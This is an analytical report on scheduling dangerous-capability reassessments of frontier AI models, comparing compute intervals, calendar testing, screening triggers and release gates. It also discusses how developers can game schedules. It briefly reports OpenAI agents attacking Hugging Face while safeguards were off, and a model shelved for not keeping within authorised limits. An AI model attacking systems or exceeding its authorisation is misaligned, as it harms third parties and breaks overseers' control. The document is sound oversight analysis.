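# When to Reassess Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capabilities: Alternatives to Compute-Based Intervals

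## What a reassessment schedule is for and how compute intervals work

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models (often called frontier models) test them for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. The results influence whether a company releases a model, how tightly it guards the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy) and sometimes whether it keeps training. But each test covers only the model as it was that day. Developers continue to train their models, give them new tools and find better ways of prompting them, so a finding that a model lacks some dangerous ability becomes outdated. A reassessment schedule is the rule that sets when the next thorough test is due. The trigger is the event or reading that makes the test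 due, such as a date or a test score.

From 2023, the best-known schedules were based on computing power. A developer had to test again once the computing power behind a model had grown by a certain multiple. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published rules of this kind. The companies have since largely moved away from these rules, but any replacement still has to address the same problem.

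### Thresholds, full assessments and buffers

A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which a developer needs stronger safeguards. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company's voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This definition does not translate directly into a test score. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that someone must first decide how much help counts as meaningful and which weapons are in scope. Developers also cannot ethically test the whole process of obtaining and using such a weapon, so they use proxies, such as a multiple-choice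 test on synthesising a pathogen.

The translation is somewhat easier in cybersecurity. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives an example in which a system reaches the threshold if, 10% of the time, it can write code that spreads between machines on a network and does damage, such as wiping a server. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company's Astra model meets its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

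A full assessment thoroughly tests whether a model has a dangerous capability. It includes red-teaming, in which specialists try to misuse the model, and ends with a written decision. In Anthropic's 2025 version, staff had to argue that they had found the most likely routes to harm, then test copies of the model without the safety training that might hide an ability. They also had to work seriously on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) to bring out what a model can do, and informally forecast how scores would change before the next round. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then made the decision. If staff could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, the company would act as though the model had crossed it.

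Elicitation can greatly change the result of an assessment. Shah and colleagues cite work in which researchers improved performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times by letting the model use tools and reason step by step, among other techniques. An assessment without these techniques would have badly understated what the model could do.

This work requires people and takes weeks. Some assessments need human participants who attempt a difficult task with the model's help, and others need experts to grade free-form answers. Anthropic aimed to reach a decision within about a month of the trigger. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It had spent the extra days improving elicitation, and it then lengthened the interval to six months so that staff would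 not have to rush. It also admits that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, though it judged the resulting risk to be low. A schedule that is too tight can therefore lead a developer to run more assessments but do them less well.

Evaluations "can't be run constantly in practice", as Shah and colleagues put it, but a developer does not want a model to cross a capability threshold between two of them. The usual solution is a safety buffer, the distance below the threshold at which the developer acts. Shah and colleagues say the buffer can be set in effective compute or in months. The developer picks the buffer, works out what a model that far below the threshold would score on the evaluations, and starts preparing safeguards when a model reaches that score.

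The buffer must be at least as wide as the growth the schedule allows between assessments, plus a margin for growth during the assessment itself. If the next assessment comes due after a fourfold increase, a sixfold buffer leaves a factor of 1.5 to spare. With a threefold buffer, a model could pass one assessment and cross the threshold before the next. The detection lag is the time between that crossing and the start of the full assessment that finds it, and the overshoot is how far past the threshold the model has gone by then.

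Buffers also need tests that measure how far a model is from a dangerous capability. Shah and colleagues prefer evaluations that capture gradual improvement to ones that give only a pass or fail. A saturated benchmark, on which models score so high that it no longer separates them, is no use for this.

### Effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. On its own it understates progress, because researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations. Effective compute corrects for this, so that people can compare models trained with different methods on one scale. If a developer uses twice the compute, and better algorithms make each operation count for twice as much, effective compute has grown fourfold:

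2 (compute) × 2 (algorithmic efficiency) = 4

Nobody can measure algorithmic efficiency directly, so Anthropic defined effective compute by results. A K-fold increase is the improvement on relevant tasks that a developer would have got by multiplying the older model's training compute by K. For example, if the older model scored 50 on a set of coding and science tests, and the company's trend line implies a score of 60 with four times the compute, then a new model that scores 60 counts as a fourfold increase, even if its developer used only twice the compute. The effective compute figure that triggers a reassessment is therefore an estimate that depends on the choice of tests, their weights and the shape of the trend line. Anthropic called the method an open research question and reserved the right to replace it.

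### The compute rule in practice

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) contains the best-known version of the company's rule. Staff would routinely compare models with the last one that had been fully assessed. A new full assessment was due if effective compute had increased fourfold, as measured by automated tests in risky domains, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also call for an assessment at any time. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (December 2023) set the interval at a twofold increase in effective compute, and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024) set it at a sixfold increase.

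How many months those multiples represent depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows by a constant factor *g* each year, an *m*-fold interval lasts 12 × ln *m* / ln *g* months. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two growth rates as illustrations, not measurements. The baseline is ninefold growth (three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency), which becomes 81-fold if the rate of progress doubles. If the ninefold growth takes one year, the intervals are as follows.

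| Interval | Months at 9× a year | Months at 81× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Fourfold | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| Sixfold | 9.8 | 4.9 |

At the slower rate, Anthropic would have reached its six-month limit before its fourfold compute interval, so the time limit would have triggered the reassessment. The compute interval matters most when progress speeds up.

With a compute interval, a developer can set the multiple in advance, before anyone knows which product launch the next assessment will disrupt, and the time between assessments shrinks automatically as compute growth accelerates. Compute is also known to drive capability. Shah and colleagues base their approach on an assumption they call continuity, which is that general capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps as long as inputs such as compute and research effort rise fairly gradually. They explicitly do not assume a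 limit on progress per calendar year, since AI systems might speed up AI research. Under these assumptions, a buffer measured in effective compute is safer than one measured in months. However, the assumptions concern general capabilities, and a particular dangerous skill could still emerge abruptly while average capability rises smoothly.

Another strength of Anthropic's version was that small improvements accumulated, because staff compared each new model with the last one fully assessed rather than with its immediate predecessor. Three successive 1.5-fold improvements make a total of about 3.4, and a fourth raises it to about 5, past the fourfold mark at which an assessment is due. The rule could also apply before there was a product. If a training run will end at 16 times the effective compute of the last assessed model, it reaches the fourfold mark roughly a quarter of the way through,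 assuming the algorithms stay the same during the run.

### Where the rule falls short

The most serious weakness of compute intervals is that they can miss progress made after the main phase of training. Anthropic's definition referred to a pretrained model, one that has learned from a large body of data but has not yet had the further training that turns it into a product. Developers get much of a model's practical ability later, from fine-tuning, better prompts, and software that lets the model use tools and work through long tasks. Changes of this kind produced the 20-fold gain on the cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic added the six-month condition because it had no metric for such changes. This was sensible, but it meant the compute rule needed a calendar rule beside it from the start.

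The estimate also leaves the developer considerable discretion. A company that wanted to delay an assessment could give more weight to tests on which its models had improved slowly, or shift its effort from pretraining to fine-tuning. A developer can also use its discretion to be more cautious. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if a model fell just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. But outsiders had little chance of telling how a developer had used its discretion, since they had neither the trend line nor the test results behind it.

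The buffer was no firmer than the interval. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic disclosed that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer mentioned in its earlier policy, because it could not predict buffers with confidence using its techniques. It had relied instead on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal while capabilities were improving smoothly with scale, and it may well have been right, but the public learned about this only because the company chose to report it.

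Perplexity, a more recently proposed measure, has similar problems. It measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. Late in 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit. They favoured basing the limits on perplexity combined with other evaluations. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. The values OpenAI has published come from its internal code, and third parties cannot verify them.

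### What remains of it

Little of the compute rule seems to remain as of December 2026. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under Version 3.4, in effect since July, the company reports on risk every three to six months rather than at a set multiple of compute, and it adds an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

The evidence for Google DeepMind is older. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's statement that it may test more often if the rate of progress suggests "our safety buffer is no longer adequate". The reviewers gave the company 10% for evaluation frequency because it explained neither what the buffer was nor what determined how often it ran the tests. The company had presumably dropped its sixfold compute interval by then, since a published interval would have explained at least the test frequency.

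OpenAI's position is the least settled. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, ties reviews to stages of development, with one safety review before a model can move from research to internal deployment (use by the company's own employees, often before any public release) and another before it goes to outside users. OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's framework could conceivably still include a compute multiple, but neither company now gives it a prominent place.

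### The alternatives, and three tests for them

A developer could use four other schedules instead of compute intervals. It can carry out a full assessment before each release, regardless of how much compute the model used. It can reassess on fixed dates, say every six months. It can run automated evaluations on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points during training. Or it can run a screening evaluation, a usually automated test that takes few resources to run, as often as it likes, and carry out a full assessment when the score reaches a preset alert level.

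Burden and resistance to gaming are two of the tests for comparing the alternatives with compute intervals. Burden is the staff time, expert hours and computing that a schedule uses in a year, plus any delay to the developer's work. A schedule does badly on this test if it triggers many full assessments of models that are nowhere near a threshold. Resistance to gaming is how hard it is to postpone or weaken an assessment while still obeying the letter of the rule. Compute intervals do only moderately well on this test, because the developer produces the estimate that determines when an assessment is due.

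A schedule's predictability depends on who can tell when the next assessment is due, and how far ahead. This matters because specialists in biological weapons or network intrusion are not available at a day's notice. A developer using a compute interval can estimate the date from its own training plans. A regulator, or an outside testing group that has to keep people free for the work, usually cannot see those plans and has to wait for the developer to notify it.

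## Measuring a schedule by lag, overshoot and cost

A developer that runs full assessments more often will find a threshold crossing sooner but spend more on assessments. To compare schedules, it has to quantify both the delay and the cost. Reliability engineers worked out much of the mathematics decades ago to decide how often to inspect equipment that can fail unnoticed. Most of it applies to AI models, although two of the inputs are unknown and may remain so for some time.

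### How far a model gets before anyone knows

Suppose a model crosses a capability threshold at time *x*. The next full assessment starts at time *s* and takes *D* months to produce a decision. The detection lag is *s* − *x*. The overshoot includes growth during the assessment as well as during the lag, because developers keep improving their models while the assessors work. If capability grows at a steady rate of *g* a month, then

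overshoot = *g* × (lag + *D*)

Measuring growth in doublings of effective compute is useful because doublings can be added across months. Ninefold growth a year, the baseline in Anthropic's illustration, is 3.17 doublings a year, or about 0.26 a month. If a model crosses a threshold two months before a one-month assessment starts, the overshoot by the end of the assessment is about 0.8 doublings, or a factor of 1.7.

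Under a calendar schedule, assessments start every *T* months. The worst case is a model that crosses the threshold just after an assessment begins, because the assessors are testing the earlier version. The lag is then *T*, and growth before the next decision is *g*(*T* + *D*), so the safety buffer must be at least this large.

Under a fourfold compute interval, growth between the starts of two assessments is two doublings, however long they take. Growth before the decision is

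2 + *gD* + *p*

where *p* is whatever post-training added that the effective compute estimate did not count. The table compares the two rules for a one-month assessment, with *p* set to zero.

| Schedule | Growth before a decision, at 9× a year | At 81× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | 3.6-fold | 13-fold |
| Every fourfold increase in effective compute | 4.8-fold | 5.8-fold |

A sixfold buffer is enough in every case except six-monthly testing at the faster rate. But under the compute rule, uncounted improvements (*p*) would use up the rest of the buffer if they were worth a 1.25-fold increase in effective compute at the slower rate, or only 1.04-fold at the faster rate. Uncounted improvements also add to the calendar figures, but they can build up for only six months, whereas a pure compute rule sets no time limit.

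### The cheapest fixed interval

A large enough buffer prevents undetected crossings altogether. If a developer cannot guarantee that, it can instead look for the interval that minimises the combined cost of testing and of late detection. Let *c* be the cost of one test, λ the number of crossings a year, and *h* the loss from a crossing that goes undetected for a full year. If *T* is now in years, the developer runs 1/*T* tests a year. A crossing is equally likely to fall anywhere between two tests, so on average it goes undetected for *T*/2. The yearly cost is therefore

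*c*/*T* + λ*hT*/2

The first term falls as *T* grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −*c*/*T*² + λ*h*/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

*T* = √(2*c*/(λ*h*))

This example uses the cost of one full assessment as its unit, so *c* = 1. It assumes one crossing every two years (λ = 0.5) and damage equal to the cost of four assessments for each month a crossing goes undetected (*h* = 48 per year). The best interval is then *T* = √(2/24) = 0.29 years, or about 3.5 months. Testing and the damage from late detection each add about 3.5 units a year. If a test costs a hundredth as much and is just as good, the best interval falls to about 10.5 days and the yearly total falls from 6.9 units to 0.7. The interval shrinks only tenfold because it is proportional to the square root of the cost of a test.

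The yearly cost is not very sensitive to moderate errors. An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises it by only 25%. Because *h* is under the square root, getting *h* wrong by a factor of four also raises the cost by 25%. Getting it wrong by a factor of 100 raises the cost to about five times the minimum.

Barlow, Hunter and Proschan studied the general version of this problem in 1963. In their model, as described in Kaio and Osaki's *Inspection policies* (1988), only an inspection can reveal that the equipment has failed, and each inspection is perfect and takes no time. The owner pays a fixed sum per inspection and a fixed rate for as long as a failure goes unnoticed. The risk of failure can change over time, and for that case *Inspection policies* gives an approximate solution, in which the number of inspections per unit of time at time *t* is √(*h* × *r*(*t*)/(2*c*)), where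 *r*(*t*) is the current risk of failure. If the risk is constant, this is the same as the formula above. In the paper's numerical example, where the risk rises with age, the exact optimal schedule has gaps of about 123, 77 and 70 time units before the first three inspections. The approximate schedule costs less than half a percent more than the optimal one.

The risk that an AI model will cross a threshold also varies. It is low while models are far below the threshold and rises as they approach it. When the risk quadruples, the interval between tests should halve. A developer that always tests every six months will probably test too often in domains where its models are weak and too rarely in those where they are close to the threshold.

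Real tests can also miss a crossing that has already happened. If each test does so with probability *b*, Kaio and Osaki's solution multiplies the best interval by √((1 − *b*)/(1 + *b*)), which shortens it. A cheap test that misses half of all crossings should run about every 6 days instead of every 10.5, at a total cost of 1.2 units a year, still far below the 6.9 units for full assessments. However, this assumes that misses are independent from one test to the next. A test that misses a capability because its designers gave the model the wrong tools will probably miss it again next week, so frequent testing does not make up for poor elicitation.

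### What full assessments take in practice

The best-documented component of a full assessment is a randomised trial in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, gave them all internet access, and gave half of them leading AI models as well. Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the core steps, against 6.6% of those without. Only nine people succeeded, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A more decisive trial would have had to be larger or longer.

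The sessions ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared on 18 February 2026. The researchers added new models as companies released them, but GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before, so the results mostly describe older models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the findings as a worst-case estimate for the frontier. At ninefold growth a year, effective compute would have grown about fourfold between the first session and publication, a full compute interval under Anthropic's old rule. The researchers presumably had results before February, but everyone else had to wait for the paper.

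The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models and had a staff member among the trial's senior authors. METR argues that the main obstacle to running more trials is finding capable staff, and that money matters less. Much of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap. METR proposes trials about every six months to check whether the benchmarks used in between can be trusted, provided developers can still tighten safeguards after a release. That role seems right, because if the trials were the only defence, the buffer would have to be more than 12-fold to cover the six months between trials and the nearly eight months from first session to publication.

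Outside testers usually get much less time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, while the external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or rerun failed tests, and tend to find only the obvious problems. In July 2026, Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that some testers were getting days where they had previously had weeks. In the buffer formula, cutting a month from *D* has the same effect as cutting a month from *T*. But a rushed assessment is more likely to miss a dangerous capability,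 and the formula does not account for that risk.

Automated tests cost far less, though prices vary widely. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) puts one run of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, at $197 on GPT-4.5 and $1.57 on DeepSeek-R1, at April 2025 prices. Agentic tests, in which a model takes many steps using tools, cost more. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports a cost of up to $2,829 for one run of GAIA, a test of general assistants, and about $9,500 for PaperBench, in which a model tries to reproduce published machine-learning research. Running PaperBench eight times to check how reliable the result is would cost about $76,000.

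Developers can cut some of these costs, but mostly on the simpler tests. The same article reports that researchers have shrunk question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping the ranking of models nearly intact. The best reduction for agent tests is a factor of 2 to 3.5. The hardest tasks, which matter most for spotting a new capability, are also expensive. In *AutoformBench* (2026), a test of advanced mathematics, running nine models cost $125,606, or nearly $14,000 each, and more than half of that was spent on tasks that at most one model could solve. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the overall cost of benchmarking has been rising even as the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls, because the newest models are larger and reason at greater length. Harder tests can also need expensive materials. The head of one testing company told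 Axios that a tougher cybersecurity benchmark would require unpublished software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each.

The hundredfold saving in the worked example is plausible, but the saving varies widely between tests. One Cybench run costs $197, about a ten-thousandth as much as the biology trial, which would cut the best interval from 3.5 months to about a day. PaperBench with eight repeats costs about a twenty-fifth as much as the trial, which would cut the interval to three weeks. Both comparisons favor the cheaper tests because they assume that a benchmark would find the same crossings as a trial with human participants.

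### The inputs nobody can estimate

A developer can work out *c* from its own accounts, but the crossing rate λ is much harder to estimate. Each company has seen only a handful of crossings, judged against thresholds that it wrote itself and sometimes revised, and the rate will change if progress speeds up. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, from the inspection literature, offers a partial solution for an owner who does not know the probability of failure. It includes a minimax schedule, which has the lowest worst-case cost, but the owner still has to know what an undetected failure costs.

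There is no credible estimate of *h* for AI. The closest thing may be a survey about the biology trial, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement from AI. Turning that into *h* would also require the yearly probability of such an outbreak, the damage it would do, and the share of that damage that earlier detection would prevent. The loss also depends on who can use the model. At least for misuse, a crossing does less damage in a model that only a few employees can reach than in a public product. The formula treats *h* as constant, but it probably rises with overshoot.

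Estimates of *h* could easily differ by more than a factor of 100, so a developer cannot use the formula to decide between monthly and yearly testing. The formula is more useful for comparing tests. If two tests are equally good at finding a crossing, the ratio of their best intervals is the square root of the ratio of their costs, whatever λ and *h* are. A developer that runs its cheap tests only as often as its expensive ones is therefore almost certainly testing too rarely.

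### Testing on events instead of dates

A developer can also reassess when some signal has moved far enough, rather than at intervals fixed in advance, as assumed so far. Control engineers call the first approach event-based sampling and the second periodic sampling. A compute interval is event-based, with effective compute as the signal, and so is a schedule in which a screening score triggers the full assessment.

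*Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) models two ways of keeping a randomly wandering quantity near zero. The periodic controller measures the quantity at fixed intervals and adjusts its correction each time. The event-based controller waits until the quantity has moved a set distance from zero, then returns it to zero at once. When both controllers act equally often on average, the quantity's variance (its average squared distance from zero) is 4.7 times as high with the periodic controller.

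Some of that gain came from the instant correction. In a fairer comparison, Åström and Bernhardsson gave the periodic controller the same correction, and its variance was still three times as high. The event-based controller acts every *d*² units of time on average and has a variance of *d*²/6, whereas resetting to zero at fixed intervals of *d*² gives a variance of *d*²/2. The periodic controller does worse because it makes some corrections when little has changed and makes others too late, after a large change.

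For AI, the distance from zero corresponds to the capability gained since the last full assessment, and the correction corresponds to the assessment. The analogy is loose because the quantity in the model moves up and down at random, while AI capability mostly rises, so the factor of three should not be applied to AI. If capability rose at a steady rate, an event-based rule would trigger at regular intervals and have no advantage over a calendar. The advantage comes from irregular progress, so an event-based schedule is most useful to a developer that cannot predict its next jump in capability.

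The result also assumes that the controller monitors the signal continuously and without error, which guarantees that the quantity never gets further than *d* from zero. Frequent measurement is a tolerable substitute for continuous monitoring. By Åström and Bernhardsson's formula, the variance is roughly 45% higher than with continuous monitoring if the controller checks about ten times as often as it acts. A real system also doesn't have to respond instantly. *Sporadic control of first order linear stochastic systems* adds a minimum time between actions, much as a developer must finish one full assessment before starting the next, and finds that event-based control can still do better than periodic control.

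Errors in the signal are a bigger problem. If the signal reads too low, it may never trigger an assessment, so the lag has no upper limit, whereas a calendar schedule starts the next assessment on its date regardless. Cheap AI tests tend to err in this direction. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, shows that agents' measured capability changes when testers raise the agents' compute cap, and that modest caps understate what models can do on cybersecurity tasks. A low cap is one of the easiest ways to make a test cheap enough to run every week.

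## Testing before each release

A release gate requires a developer to test a model before every launch. Event-based schedules depend on detecting the event reliably, and a developer is unlikely to miss its own launch. If testing shows that a model has passed a capability threshold, the developer can add safeguards, restrict who may use the model, or withhold it.

The case for testing before each release depends on three claims. First, users cause most of the harm, so a dangerous model does little damage until they can access it. Second, release is the developer's last chance to prevent that harm easily. Third, releases are public, so outsiders know when an assessment should have taken place.

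If dangerous capabilities cause harm mainly once users have the model, testing before each release has an advantage over testing at any interval. A model may cross a capability threshold undetected inside the company for months with almost no harm, provided the assessors find out before users get the model. But models can also cause harm during testing. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July 2026 while OpenAI's usual safeguards were off for testing.

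### Whether release is the last cheap chance

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and the developer cannot get them back, so its last chance to control access is before release. If it keeps the weights and offers the model over the internet, it can still withdraw the model, switch off a feature or block a user. These steps are more disruptive after launch because customers have built products on the model. They also come too late for some kinds of harm, since the developer cannot take back instructions that a user already has.

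Release is also an awkward time to discover a problem. By then, the developer has paid for the training and may have promised customers a date. If the necessary safeguards don't exist yet, the launch has to wait while staff build them. To avoid this, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has staff start on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal decision. For models at its "Critical" level, the framework requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results.

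Still, release gates have delayed products. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A White House official said the company had volunteered its plans to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the finding 25 days later and then launched the model with limits on its most powerful cyber tools.

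OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October 2026. It shelved the release in September because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that its safety requirements slow its releases.

A rule requiring reassessment after each fourfold increase in effective compute might not have covered GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks before, and at ninefold growth a year, effective compute grows by a factor of 1.2 in a month. OpenAI still had to decide whether to launch the new model, and it held the model back because of how it behaved, not because of a new dangerous capability. Testing before release therefore worked only because OpenAI was testing for more than capabilities. The decision shows that a developer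 can hold back a finished model for safety reasons. But OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, so the decision is weak evidence of what the company would do under less scrutiny.

A gate also leaves open how strict the decision has to be. OpenAI had once said that it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Under the 2025 revision, Fortune (2025) reports, it would release high-risk models with appropriate safeguards, and would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards in this way only if it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Even so, a competitor's launch can lower the standard a model has to meet.

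### What counts as a release

A new flagship model clearly counts as a release, but developers also update models without renaming them, train smaller and cheaper models to imitate larger ones (distillation), connect existing models to new tools, and open restricted models to more users. Any of these changes could give users access to a dangerous capability. Requiring a full assessment for each one would be very expensive, but developers could easily avoid a rule that covered only models with new names.

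OpenAI's list of covered deployments is among the more detailed attempts to define which releases need testing. The latest published version of the Preparedness Framework, which contains the list, appears to be from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI promised a rewrite in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) but does not appear to have published it, and it still linked to the 2025 version when it designated Astra as Critical in September.

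The 2025 framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing safeguards report addresses the risks. Its examples include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, and agents that substantially advance the capability frontier, even if only employees use them. It also covers major changes in how people can use an existing model, and updates or distilled models with unexpectedly large capability gains. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, decides ambiguous cases.

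California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, is less specific. A large developer must publish a report, including a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each developer to explain in its published framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to qualify. OpenAI's framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), allows lighter tests for updated models. It mentions "materially" changed capabilities as a possible reason to update a report but gives no number for how large the change must be.

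| Change | OpenAI's 2025 framework | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| New frontier model | Covered if OpenAI plans to release it externally | Report due |
| Update under the same name | Covered if capability rises unexpectedly far | Report due if the modification is substantial |
| Distilled version | Same test as for an update | Possibly exempt, because the law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
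| New tool or feature | Covered if it makes the existing reports no longer applicable | Unclear, since the model itself may be unchanged |
| Wider access | Same test as for a new tool; publishing weights and allowing fine-tuning are listed examples | Unclear, for the same reason |

OpenAI's rule for updates is somewhat circular, because whether the framework requires a test depends on whether the update has made the model unexpectedly capable, which the company cannot know until someone tests it. A footnote adds that a model distilled or fine-tuned from one below the "High" threshold will ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly. This makes sense for distillation, because a smaller model that imitates a larger one will usually be weaker, but it is riskier for fine-tuning, which can add skills the original model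 lacked. In practice, the rule works only if the company runs at least a quick test on every update.

OpenAI's framework handles changes in tools and access better than SB 53 does, and compute-based intervals miss such changes altogether. A model that is newly able to run code for hours may be far more dangerous even though its weights are the same, and OpenAI's wording covers this where the law's may not. Astra is a good example of the access problem. If OpenAI later opened the restricted cyber tools to everyone, the model's capabilities would not change, but OpenAI could no longer argue in a safeguards report that the people with access are trustworthy, which is one of the arguments it allows. The sensible response would be to reassess the safeguards and keep the capability results, which is much less work than a full assessment.

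Penalties add only a little pressure. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The paper also found that most of the 12 companies it studied used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps. OpenAI's passage on lighter tests is similarly weak, saying that the company "may from time to time" run them.

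### Missing reports and what outsiders could see

Two disputes from spring 2025 show how much depends on definitions. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published a model card, its summary of the model's testing, about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it would publish the card when the model became generally available, and that it had already tested the model for safety. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a commitment made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments.

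OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a safety report. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it would not get one because it was not a frontier model. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, later added that the model was no more intelligent than o3, another OpenAI model, and introduced no new ways of interacting with it. This is a reasonable argument for skipping a full assessment, since a model that is weaker than an assessed one in every dangerous domain is unlikely to cross a new threshold. But OpenAI did not publish its report on o3 until two days after it launched GPT-4.1, so outsiders could not check the comparison at launch.

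Neither dispute proves that a company skipped its tests, because a developer can assess a model without publishing the results. But the disputes do support the claim that releases are visible, since critics could see and use the models and quickly noticed that the reports were missing. Under a compute interval, they would not have known whether an assessment was due.

Outsiders can't always tell when a model has been released. A company that hosts its own model can change it without telling anyone, and customers may notice only that the answers seem different. It is also harder to classify a preview for selected partners. SB 53 does not count access as deployment if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so a large "evaluation" programme could resemble a launch without counting as deployment.

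Some outside groups can now examine models before release. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to its internal models and systems. Depending on the project, this can include checkpoints, source code and training data. METR's two assessments focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will examine some unreleased models. These four groups now depend less on launch dates for access, though the public and regulators without such agreements still depend mostly on releases.

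### Relabelling and splitting

A company can postpone a report by calling a model "experimental" or "not frontier" while people are already using it. A rule can prevent this by defining release by who can use the model rather than by what the company calls it. For example, it could cover any model available to more than a set number of people outside the company, including free previews. Such a rule would have covered Gemini 2.5 Pro on its first day.

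Splitting one advance into many small updates is harder to prevent. If a developer treats any update that increases effective compute by less than 1.5-fold as minor, it could ship eight updates of 1.3-fold each, a total gain of about 8.2-fold, without a full assessment. Anthropic's former compute rule, which counted growth from the last full assessment, would have required a new one at the sixth update, when the total reached 4.8-fold. OpenAI's framework does not give a baseline for an "unexpectedly significant" increase, and a company that plans a series of small gains presumably expects each of them.

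This can happen even when developers are not trying to game the rule, because frequent small updates are normal in software. A release gate should therefore use Anthropic's baseline. That brings back the problem of estimating progress, but underestimating it can then delay an assessment only until the next release that clearly counts as a new model.

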